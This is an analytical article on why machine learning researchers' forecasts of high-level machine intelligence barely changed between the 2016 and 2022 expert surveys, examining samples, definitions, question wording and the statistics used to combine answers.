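# Why machine learning researchers' forecasts of human-level AI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys

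## What did the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys ask, and whom?

Since 2016, several teams have surveyed machine learning researchers about when machines will be able to do everything that people can do. Three of these surveys, in 2016, 2019 and 2022, went to authors at the same two academic conferences, and each time the combined answer gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by a year close to 2060. Between the second and third surveys, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays and simple programs from a short prompt. A number of other forecasters brought their estimates forward in that period, but the conference authors' combined estimate barely moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that much the same questions yielded 2047 in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. That was thirteen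 years earlier than the estimate from 2022. Who responded and what they were asked may partly explain why the estimate barely changed for six years and then jumped.

### The samples

All three teams recruited researchers who had published at two of the field's leading yearly meetings, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Such a researcher could be a famous professor or a doctoral student with a single paper. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that its respondents had a median career length of six years and that 82% worked in academia. These researchers know how to build AI systems, but they weren't selected for skill at forecasting.

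Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They wrote to authors from the 2015 meetings and offered a payment. To keep the questionnaire to about twelve minutes, they gave each person a random subset of the questions, so no forecasting question reached all 352 respondents. The headline forecast is based on about 260 responses, and an alternative version about occupations is based on fewer than a hundred.

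Zhang then led the 2019 survey, with colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. It is not part of AI Impacts' own series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a technical error left some questions out of the form sent to part of the sample, so they sent a corrected version the following March. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise over time, and two wrote uninterpretable text. That left 296, of whom 289 contributed to the forecast of human-level AI.

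The same team also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 about three years after they were first surveyed. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match new answers to old ones for 49 of them. This is called a panel sample because it follows the same people over time. The main samples in all three years are cross-sectional, meaning that each is a new group drawn from the population at the time.

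In 2022, Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun repeated the 2016 survey with almost no changes to the questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they randomly split the 2021 conference authors between their survey and another group's, then wrote to everyone in their half whose email address they could find. The field had grown so fast that their half was still more than two and a half times as long as the entire 2016 mailing list. People who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 received the same questions as before, so that AI Impacts could follow individuals as well as groups.

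| | 2016 | 2019, main sample | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at | NIPS and ICML 2015 | NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | NeurIPS and ICML 2021 (random half) |
| Fieldwork | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 16 September to 13 October 2019; corrected batch 10 to 14 March 2020 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 |
| Contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 | about 4,271 |
| Responded | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) |
| Responses behind the main forecast | 259, before cleaning | 289 | 461 |
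| Main report | Grace and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | AI Impacts |

In each survey, roughly four in five invited authors did not respond, and the famous date near 2060 comes from the answers of a few hundred people.

### What counts as human-level AI

In 2016 and 2022 the main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. The questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

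Read literally, this definition is very demanding. A machine surgeon that matches the best human surgeon but costs ten times as much would not meet it. Nor would software that handles all office work if no robot could rewire an old house, since "every task" includes physical ones. But the definition requires only that machines could do the work, so HLMI could arrive while every hospital still employs people. Grace and colleagues chose the strict wording on purpose. They modelled their question on an earlier survey, which had required only that a machine perform "most human professions" about as well as a typical person, and they pointed out that a looser definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

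The 2016 and 2022 surveys asked a smaller group of respondents about nearly the same milestone in a different way. These respondents first estimated when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when it would. Finally, they were asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". This definition also requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, and it also considers only feasibility.

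If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet respondents put FAOL many decades later. The headline date near 2060 comes only from the HLMI question, so quoting it as what researchers expect leaves out their much later forecast for FAOL.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the target for their main sample. They kept the abbreviation but used it for "human-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines are collectively able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". "Almost all" meant more than 90%, and "economically relevant" tasks were those in O\*NET, a widely used database of what people in current occupations do. This target is weaker than the earlier one in several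 ways. Machines may still be unable to do up to a tenth of the tasks, which could exempt a good deal of awkward manual work. They have to beat only the median paid worker of 2019, and they need not be cheaper than people. The wording for this sample also omits the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

The new definition's finite list of tasks and named comparison group would make it easier to settle whether the event has happened. But the new target is also weaker, so people with the same views should give an earlier date for it. An unchanged date under the new definition therefore does not necessarily mean unchanged views. For this reason, AI Impacts regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own surveys. The exception is the 49-person panel, whose members saw the strict 2016 wording both times.

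### Two ways of asking for a date

In every survey, the researchers divided respondents between two question formats. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities format estimated how many years it would take for the probability that HLMI exists to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-years format estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

A hypothetical computer vision researcher answering the 2016 survey thinks HLMI is conceivable by the early 2030s, about as likely as not by the mid-2050s, and very probable by the early 2100s. On the fixed-probabilities form, she would write 15, 40 and 100 years. On the fixed-years form, the same belief would lead her to write something like 5%, 20% and 50%. Both sets of answers include a 50% chance in 40 years, and the other answers are further points on the same curve.

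A perfectly consistent person would answer that way. Each respondent saw only one format, however, and the two halves of the 2016 sample gave inconsistent answers. AI Impacts reports that the median answer was 40 years for a 50% chance in one half, and a 30% chance in 40 years in the other.

The 40-year horizon was a mistake. The designers had meant to ask about 50 years, as they did for occupations and narrower tasks, but Grace and colleagues kept 40 in later ESPAI surveys so that the answers would stay comparable. The 2017 paper on the first survey lists the years as 10, 25 and 50, which matches neither form. In 2019, Zhang's team asked their main sample about 50 years and the panel about 40. The horizon matters because someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years hasn't named a year for 50%. That year is later than the last year on the form, so it has to be extrapolated from a fitted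 curve.

For each respondent, the researchers find the gamma distribution that comes closest to the three pairs of years and probabilities. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so its cumulative curve usually won't pass through all three points. For the invented vision researcher, the best curve gives about 13%, 50% and 92% at the years where she wrote 10%, 50% and 90%, which is close enough. The curve always rises from zero towards 100%, so it cannot properly represent someone who thinks that HLMI may never come.

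For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the researchers then averaged these individual curves year by year, giving the two formats equal weight. The headline figure from this aggregate forecast is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues preferred to draw a single curve from the median shape and median scale across respondents, though for 2019 the two methods gave nearly the same 50% date.

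### What the respondents could have seen

The 2016 fieldwork took place in spring, before large language models existed in anything like their present form, so respondents could not have reacted to them. GPT-2 was announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model that learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could then write coherent paragraphs. The company at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The 2019 fieldwork began seven months after the announcement, so those respondents had had time to take GPT-2 into account.

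The 2019 survey's respondents could not have taken GPT-3 into account, because OpenAI's researchers published it at the end of May 2020, about eleven weeks after the last corrected questionnaire came in. HISTORY.com's editors write in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That was more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had. The GPT-3 paper appeared that year at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences from which the surveys drew their recipients, so most of the authors who received the 2022 questionnaire had probably heard of it.

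By 2022, respondents had more evidence of AI progress to consider. In April, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes and work through arithmetic problems in steps, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which produced detailed pictures from written descriptions. AI Impacts ran its survey from 12 June to 3 August, so respondents answered after the announcements of GPT-3, PaLM and DALL-E 2, but before ChatGPT came out on 30 November and chatbots became widely used. By the next ESPAI, in October 2023, ChatGPT had been available for almost eleven months and its more capable successor, GPT-4, for seven.

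The agreement between the 2016 and 2019 surveys doesn't show how researchers reacted to GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Only a comparison of 2019 with 2022 could show that, and it is the weakest comparison because the main 2019 sample was given the looser definition and the 2022 sample the strict one. Comparing 2016 with 2022 keeps the wording constant but combines four years before GPT-3 with two years after it. If researchers had grown more cautious up to 2020 and less cautious afterwards, the 2016 and 2022 forecasts could still have been about the same.

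## How much did the forecast date move between 2016 and 2022?

The published date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one or two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues put the 2016 figure at 45 years, or 2061, and AI Impacts first put the 2022 figure at 2059. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues instead give 2060 for the 2022 survey and describe the change since 2016 as a single year. Analysts calculated all these dates from respondents' answers in several steps, and their choices can shift a date by more than the difference between the surveys.

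### From three answers to one date

To fit a gamma curve to a respondent's three answers, the analysts choose the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's at those three points. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape controls how the chance of HLMI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, changes over time. With a shape of 1, that chance is the same every year, and the curve is exponential. With a larger shape, the chance starts low and climbs.

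For simplicity, the next step uses three invented respondents whose forecasts follow exponential curves. Each curve depends only on its median *m*, the number of years at which the respondent's probability of HLMI reaches 50%. The probability of HLMI within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), so the probability that it has not yet arrived halves every *m* years. Ada has a median of 15 years, Ben of 40 and Carla of 120.

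| Years from the survey | Ada | Ben | Carla | Mean of curves | Median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 16% | 6% | 20% | 16% |
| 38 | 83% | 48% | 20% | 50% | 48% |
| 40 | 84% | 50% | 21% | 52% | 50% |
| 120 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 50% | 79% | 87.5% |

With the averaging used for 2016 and 2022, the combined curve reaches 50% after about 38 years, which becomes the headline figure. Zhang and colleagues used median parameters for 2019. All three invented respondents have a shape of 1 and Ben has the middle scale, so that method gives Ben's curve, which reaches 50% at 40 years.

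The two 50% dates are only two years apart, but the curves behind them are quite different. The mean of curves is flatter. It starts higher because Ada assigns a lot of probability to early dates, and it ends lower because Carla's lower probabilities pull it down. It reaches 79% at 120 years, compared with 87.5% for the median-parameters curve, and doesn't reach 90% until year 221, compared with year 133.

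The methods also respond differently when one person changes her forecast. Suppose Ada tries GPT-3 and cuts her median from 15 years to 5, while Ben's and Carla's forecasts stay the same. The mean of curves now reaches 50% at 27 years, about ten years sooner than before. The median-parameters curve is still Ben's and reaches 50% at 40 years. If instead Carla decides that HLMI is a thousand years away, the mean moves out to 49 years and the median again stays the same. Using medians protects the result from outliers, but it can also miss a real change among people who were already at one end of the range.

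Zhang and colleagues had registered a plan to average the curves, as in 2016, but used median parameters instead. They cite evidence that median parameters produce more accurate forecasts, and they argue that averaging pulls the combined probabilities towards the middle. They also ran the planned method as a check.

They take the median shape and the median scale separately, so the two can come from different people. For example, three respondents with shapes of 1, 2 and 3 and scales of 10, 50 and 20 years would have curves that reach 50% at about 7, 84 and 53 years. A curve with the median shape (2) and the median scale (20 years) reaches 50% at about 34 years, almost twenty years before the middle respondent's curve does. The difference seems to have been much smaller in 2019, when averaging the curves gave nearly the same date.

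### The dates by method

In the table below, the horizons for the median-parameters rows are the date minus the survey year. The others are the published horizons.

| Survey and method | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Horizon for 50% | Analysis by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, mean of curves | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years | Grace and colleagues |
| 2016, median parameters | 2032 | 2058 | 42 years | Zhang and colleagues |
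| 2019, median parameters | 2034 | 2060 | 41 years | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2022, mean of curves, first publication | | 2059 | 37 years | AI Impacts |
| 2022, mean of curves, journal version | 2029 | 2060 | 37 years | Grace and colleagues |

The forecasts from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, 2061 and 2060, come from averaged curves, while the 2019 forecast, also 2060, comes from median parameters. When Zhang and colleagues applied their own 2019 method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058. The direction of the change between 2016 and 2019 therefore depends on the method. The forecast moved two years later if both dates are calculated their way, but one year earlier if 2060 is compared with the original 2061. Grace and colleagues give a third date for the 2016 answers, 2057, when comparing their respondents with those of a different survey, so the dates drawn from that one set of answers span four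 years.

The gap between 2059 and 2060 for the 2022 survey seems easier to explain. AI Impacts calculated a horizon of 36.6 years, rounded it to 37 and added it to 2022. Since the fieldwork took place in the middle of the year, 37 years later is the middle of 2059, and rounding alone could make that 2060. The later analysis may also have cleaned the data slightly differently. The journal version keeps the 37-year horizon, so the extra year is not evidence that respondents changed their minds.

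The method of combining answers matters much more at the start of the curve. Averaging the 2016 respondents' curves gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. Using the median parameters from the same answers gives a 2% chance by 2025 and doesn't reach 10% until 2032. This seven-year gap is larger than any movement of the 50% date between the surveys.

### Does the calculation distort the result?

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Adamczewski analysed the calculation and rewrote it in new code. The report uses answers from the 2023 survey, so its numbers don't apply to 2016 or 2022. Most of its criticisms still apply to those surveys, because their analysts fitted and averaged curves in the same way.

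When a gamma curve misses some of the three points a respondent gave, it changes part of that respondent's answer. Adamczewski found the typical fit acceptable but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. This is partly because the fitting method squares differences in probability, so it treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%, although near 99% such a gap can turn "very likely" into "practically certain". One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which overstates the respondent's odds by a factor of 777.

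The poor fits have little effect on the headline dates. The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski tried a different rule for measuring the fit, several other families of curves, or a flexible type of curve that passes through all three points exactly. Adamczewski does not fully understand why, but suggests that the many decent fits outweigh the bad ones. The poor fits also tend to be wrong at the 10% or 90% answer rather than the 50% answer, which should help keep the 50% date steady.

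Combining the curves is the step that can change the result. Averaging probabilities rather than years keeps a few enormous answers from dominating, since no respondent can give less than 0% or more than 100% for any year. For example, respondents in 2023 who were asked for the number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 50 years but a mean of about 457,000. Averaging probabilities also makes it possible to include people who answered "never". For the 2022 data, Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with the largest number that anyone else had given. For 2023 they used 100 million years, and they found that the exact size of this number made no difference to the results.

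Averaging probabilities has a weakness too, which Adamczewski illustrates with two pairs of forecasts. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is still 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller. The geometric mean of odds, an alternative, gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. So when the mean of curves gives a 10% chance within nine years, it largely reflects the people who thought early arrival quite likely and depends little on how firmly others ruled it out. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the very low probabilities should be taken at face value, and extreme forecasts are often overconfident. The alternative also breaks down on these surveys, because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% can make the whole result 0%.

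Adamczewski settles on the median respondent's probability in each year. This is close to the 2019 method but not identical, since it never separates shape from scale. As in the example with Ada, Ben and Carla, the curve starts below the mean of curves and later overtakes it. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean and chooses it mainly for convenience, since the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. The two approaches again gave similar 50% dates for HLMI.

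Adamczewski would also combine the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), a nearly identical milestone with much later forecasts, into one headline number. Otherwise readers tend to pick one. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

In the averaged forecasts, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI barely moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. The date for a 10% chance moved four years later, from 2025 to 2029, so the gap between the two dates shrank from 36 years to 31. It is better to report both dates, because the 50% date that people usually quote doesn't show this change.

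### How precise are the dates?

All three surveys show 95% confidence intervals as shaded bands around the combined curve rather than as a range of years for the 50% date. The analysts compute each band by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new sample from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, recalculate the combined curve, and repeat this 10,000 times. The band covers the middle 95% of the results.

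Such a band measures how much the combined forecast would vary between random samples of respondents from the same population. It does not account for the four out of five authors who never answered, or measure how much the respondents disagree. Adamczewski points out that an interval containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, and therefore prefers to shade the range of the middle half of respondents.

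The bands can be roughly converted into years. If individual probabilities for 2061 have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible given how widely the answers range, the average over the 259 people behind the 2016 forecast has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. The combined curve rises by a little under one point a year near its midpoint, so five points correspond to between five and six years. The same reasoning gives three to four years for 2022, which had 461 responses and a slightly steeper curve.

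The uncertainty about the difference between the surveys is larger than either of these, at six to seven years in each direction. The observed movement of a year or two is therefore compatible with a true shift from about eight years earlier to about five years later. The surveys could easily have missed a modest change in researchers' views, though they could have detected a move in the forecast date to 2040.

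Zhang and colleagues compared the combined forecast curves from 2016 and 2019 over the years 2019 to 2080. The area between the curves, measured here by the Wasserstein metric, was 1.8 years, and the largest vertical gap, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, was 4.3 percentage points. They then used randomization tests, which shuffle the labels "2016" and "2019" among the respondents many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. This happened about 60% of the time for the area and 65% for the vertical gap, so chance could easily produce differences this large.

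When Zhang and colleagues included the recontacted 2016 respondents, who had moved later, the area grew to 2.9 years, but 29% of the shuffles produced an area at least as large. So, as a rough guide, the area would have had to reach five or six years to be statistically significant. Their finding of no significant difference is compatible with a real shift of three or four years in either direction, on top of whatever the looser 2019 definition may have hidden.

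### Date and horizon

AI Impacts reported in its first summary of the 2022 survey that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. That is correct, even though the forecast date moved only one or two years earlier. The horizon fell from 45 years to a little under 37, but six of those eight years passed between the two surveys, and only the remaining two reflect an earlier date.

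Similarly, a train passenger who expects to arrive at noon has an hour to go at 11:00 and fifty minutes to go at 11:10, even though the passenger has learned nothing new about the train.

The questionnaires use horizons, or numbers of years from the survey, and analysts add the survey year to get the dates in the headlines. A person who gave exactly the same answers in 2016 and 2022 would therefore have moved her forecast date six years later. If the whole sample had done so, the 2022 headline date would have been 2067, so the researchers weren't simply choosing the same comfortable horizon each time.

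### What would "no update" look like?

Even if opinions about AI had not changed between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date should have slipped later than 2061. The combined 2016 forecast gave HLMI a small chance of arriving before 2022. By 2022 everybody knew it had not arrived, so the remaining probability lay further in the future.

The size of the slip depends on the shape of the curve. Ada, Ben and Carla's exponential curves are one extreme. For each of them, the chance of HLMI is the same in every year that begins without it, so after six years without HLMI, Ben still expects to wait 40 years, and his date has moved six years later. At the other extreme, someone who is sure that HLMI will arrive in 2061 would learn nothing from its absence in 2022 and would keep the same date.

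The published 2016 forecast lies between these extremes, and its two known points are enough for an estimate. It gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A Weibull curve, another standard two-parameter curve for waiting times, can pass through both points exactly. Its formula is 1 − exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), with *k* about 1.17 and *λ* about 61.5 years. This calculation is illustrative and does not come from any of the survey papers.

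This curve gives a 6.3% chance of HLMI within six years of the 2016 survey. HLMI had not arrived by 2022, which left 93.7% of the original probability. The new halfway point is where the original curve reaches 6.3% plus half of that remainder, or 53.2%. This happens 48.6 years after the 2016 survey, in about 2065. Other smooth curves through the same two points would change this date by a year or so.

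By this measure, a date of 2059 or 2060 is five or six years early. The predicted wait has therefore shortened slightly, even though the forecast appears not to have moved.

However, 2065 is probably somewhat too late as a yardstick, because the calculation treats the combined curve as one person's belief. When HLMI fails to arrive, such a person would give less weight to the views of people like Ada, who had expected it soon, and more to those of people like Carla. A survey gives every respondent the same weight each time, however badly their earlier forecasts have fared. In the invented example, treating the average as one person's belief pushes the date back by almost ten years, while asking the three people again pushes it back by six. For the real survey, the slip should likewise be smaller than the calculated four years. It can't be less than zero, since learning that HLMI hasn't arrived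 yet never makes anyone's date earlier. So the "no update" date lies between 2061 and about 2065, and the 2022 forecast was between one and six years earlier. That is a slight shortening at best, and no larger than the sampling error.

At the early end of the curve, the same Weibull calculation moves the 10% date from 2025 to about 2030, close to the 2029 that the 2022 respondents gave. Their forecasts of early arrival look much like the 2016 forecasts updated for little more than the six years that had passed.

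It is also impossible to tell when the shortening took place, because the 2019 survey, taken months before GPT-3 appeared, shows either a slight lengthening or a slight shortening depending on the method. With median parameters, the 2016 forecast gave only a 2% chance of HLMI by 2025, so three years without it should have left the date at almost exactly 2058. The 2019 date was slightly later, at 2060, even though the 2019 question set an easier target. With averaged curves, three years without HLMI should have moved the date from 2061 to somewhere between 2061 and 2063, but the 2019 average was close to 2060.

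## How much do the answers depend on the wording of the question?

The 2016 and 2022 surveys gave dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that were only a year or two apart. Yet within the 2022 survey, using different forms produced a 17-year gap. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a combined forecast of 29 years from respondents who named years and 46 years from those who named probabilities. The gap was even larger when researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, which gave a 50% date of 2164, more than a century after the date for HLMI. The stable date near 2060 is informative only if these effects stayed about the same between surveys.

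### Years or probabilities

The researchers randomly assigned respondents either the fixed-probabilities form, which asks for years, or the fixed-years form, which asks for probabilities. The two halves of each sample should therefore have held much the same opinions, but the fixed-years form produced later dates for human-level AI in all four surveys (2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023).

AI Impacts published the median answers from 2016 for HLMI, for single occupations and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

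| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (last figure for 40 years) |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| An occupation among the last to go | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |
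| FAOL | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

Both halves gave a 50% chance that truck drivers' work would be automated within 10 years, and differed only over how soon automation would be nearly certain. For surgeons, one half gave a 50% chance within 30 years and the other within 50. For the job of AI researcher, one half gave a 50% chance within 50 years and the other gave 10%. The disagreement is generally larger for more distant events, so it matters much more for human-level AI than for forecasts about the next decade. A gamma curve through the last two fixed-years answers for HLMI (10% within 20 years, 30% within 40) reaches 50% after about 60 years, compared with 40 years on the other form.

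Grace and colleagues, for the 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues, for the 2019 survey, also estimated the effect by regression, which adjusts for differences in respondents' backgrounds. Both modelled the logarithm of the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level AI, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the number of years by *e*^*b*. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.34 in 2016, which makes the horizon about 29% shorter (*e*^−0.34 is 0.71), and −0.57 in 2019, which makes it about 43% shorter.

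Zhang and colleagues write "57% shorter", apparently because they read the coefficient as a percentage. That shortcut works for small coefficients but fails for one this large. The correct conversion is *e*^−0.57, which happens to be about 0.57 too, so the horizon was 57% *as long*. For someone who would have answered 60 years on the other form, the correct conversion gives 34 years and the shortcut gives 26.

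Neither estimate is precise. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1% to 49% shorter in 2016 and 17% to 61% shorter in 2019, so there is no good evidence that the effect grew. Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of their regression results would remain significant under Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many factors at once. This is less of a concern for the form than for the other factors in their regression, because they assigned the form at random and it had already made a difference in 2016. The effect appeared again in both later surveys, so the remaining doubt is mostly about its size.

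In 2023, Grace and colleagues obtained a horizon of 17 years from the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years from the fixed-years form. Both figures were 12 years lower than in 2022, so the gap between them was again 17 years, but it rose from 37% of the longer horizon to 50%.

Nobody has established why the form matters so much. One plausible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. A doubter has to write "never" or a very large number, but on the fixed-years form she can write three low percentages. Non-experts show the effect too, as AI Impacts had found for most of its questions in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs.

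Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form of the question gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two for the 2016 survey. The familiar date near 2060 is therefore a compromise between the two forms. In 2022, one half of the sample gave a date of about 2051 and the other about 2068.

This also complicates comparisons with older surveys, which used the fixed-probabilities form. AI Impacts reports that the older surveys' median dates for something like HLMI ranged from 2035 to 2050, and compares them with 2057, the median answer on the same form in 2016. Someone who compared them with the headline date of 2061 would mistake part of the format effect for a difference of opinion.

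### Tasks or occupations

The surveys led by AI Impacts gave these forecasts for the two versions of human-level AI:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 or 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between them | 77 or 75 | 104 | 69 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Responses on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 survey has two dates because Grace and colleagues give 2136 in the text of their 2025 article and 2138 in its appendix. The horizon in the original paper was 122 years, which leads to 2138. The 2136 date probably comes from the rounded figure of 120 years in that paper's abstract.

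Forecasts on the FAOL question moved 26 or 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, the period in which GPT-3 appeared. The 10% date moved 14 years later. Only the HLMI forecast was stable. A newspaper that had followed FAOL instead could have reported that researchers were becoming much more sceptical.

The evidence for that report would also have been weak, because few people answered the FAOL question and the combined curve is very flat, rising by only about 0.3 percentage points a year near its midpoint. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 40 points, as assumed earlier for HLMI, the change between the two surveys has a 95% margin of error of about 33 years in either direction, so the true change could have been zero. Forecasts for single occupations were also mixed. Grace and colleagues report later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and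 retail salespeople, but earlier ones for AI researchers. The occupation questions therefore don't firmly establish that researchers' expectations moved later, but they offer little sign that timelines generally shortened.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much too large to be chance. FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2016 the median respondent on the fixed-probabilities form put the automation of AI research 50 years away but HLMI, which includes all of AI research, only 40 years away. By 2023 the forecasts for surgeons were inconsistent in the same way. The combined forecast for automating a surgeon's job was 2053 in the 2016 survey and had since moved later, while the HLMI forecast had moved earlier, to 2047. Researchers as a group expected machines to do every task several years before machines could do a surgeon's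 job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why this happens, but they suggest several possible reasons. One is question order, because respondents answer the FAOL question only after estimating when four occupations will be automatable and naming one they expect to be among the last. In 2023 they most often named computing and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just said that such an occupation is 100 years from being automatable can hardly expect all occupations to be automatable much sooner. The 2016 medians fit this explanation, since they are almost identical for the last occupation and for FAOL.

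The HLMI question includes no such prompt to search for the hardest case, although "every task" covers it. If that is the main difference, people may have considered their FAOL answers more carefully. The list may also make people too pessimistic by leading them to dwell on obstacles. Either way, naming a last occupation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AI researcher item comes earlier in the questionnaire and its median was already later than the HLMI median.

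Another possible explanation is that only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answer about FAOL may be allowing for wars, bans or economic collapse. This could explain part of the gap, but surely not most of it. On the fixed-years form in 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. If respondents saw the two as the same event and their answers differed only because of the risk of disruption, they would have to think disruption was 99.9% likely to prevent it. The main 2019 sample also answered without this assumption, and its 50% date was 2060, well before 2100.

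Respondents may also take "task" to mean something narrower than the work an occupation involves. In machine learning, a task is often something narrow with a clear measure of success, such as labelling pictures or translating sentences. An occupation also involves working out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. A researcher who took "every task" to mean only narrow tasks could expect HLMI decades before FAOL without contradicting herself.

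Other questions in the same surveys give this reading some support. Respondents estimated how long they had worked in their research area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at the pace implied by the 2023 answers, the median time until a respondent's own area reached human level would be 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Perhaps people who answer about HLMI are thinking mainly of the problems their field already studies. But this evidence is indirect. A better test would give some respondents the FAOL question without the list of occupations, and others the HLMI question without the assumption about disruption.

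Both questions in the AI Impacts questionnaire come with an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If people who study these forecasts can misread the question, respondents, who were expected to spend about 15 minutes on the entire survey, could easily have done so too. Those who did would have had a good reason to give later dates for FAOL, since businesses can take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

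### The looser definition of 2019

The main 2019 sample was asked about an easier target, 90% of tasks instead of "every task". AI Impacts objects to comparing the 2019 results directly with its own surveys, partly because those surveys had shown that wording can strongly affect the answers.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forecasts were stable. To make the comparison fair, they recalculated the 2016 date with their own method and kept the old definition for the recontacted group. People who had seen the old definition and people who had seen the new one also did not differ significantly on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity.

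Using the same method for both years removes differences in the calculation but not in the question. The similar views about the effects on humanity are also only weak evidence, since people could expect the same consequences from two milestones they date decades apart. The recontacted group provides the best evidence. Its 50% date under the old definition moved from 2062 to 2076, but with only 49 people this change was not statistically significant.

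Those 49 people also allow a rough comparison of the two definitions within a single year. In 2019 the recontacted group forecast 2076 under the strict definition, while the main sample forecast 2060 under the looser one. That 16-year gap is in the expected direction, but the recontacted group's forecast had already been four years later than the full sample's in 2016, which leaves about 12 years that the new definition might explain. This figure is very uncertain because the group was small and the definitions were not assigned at random.

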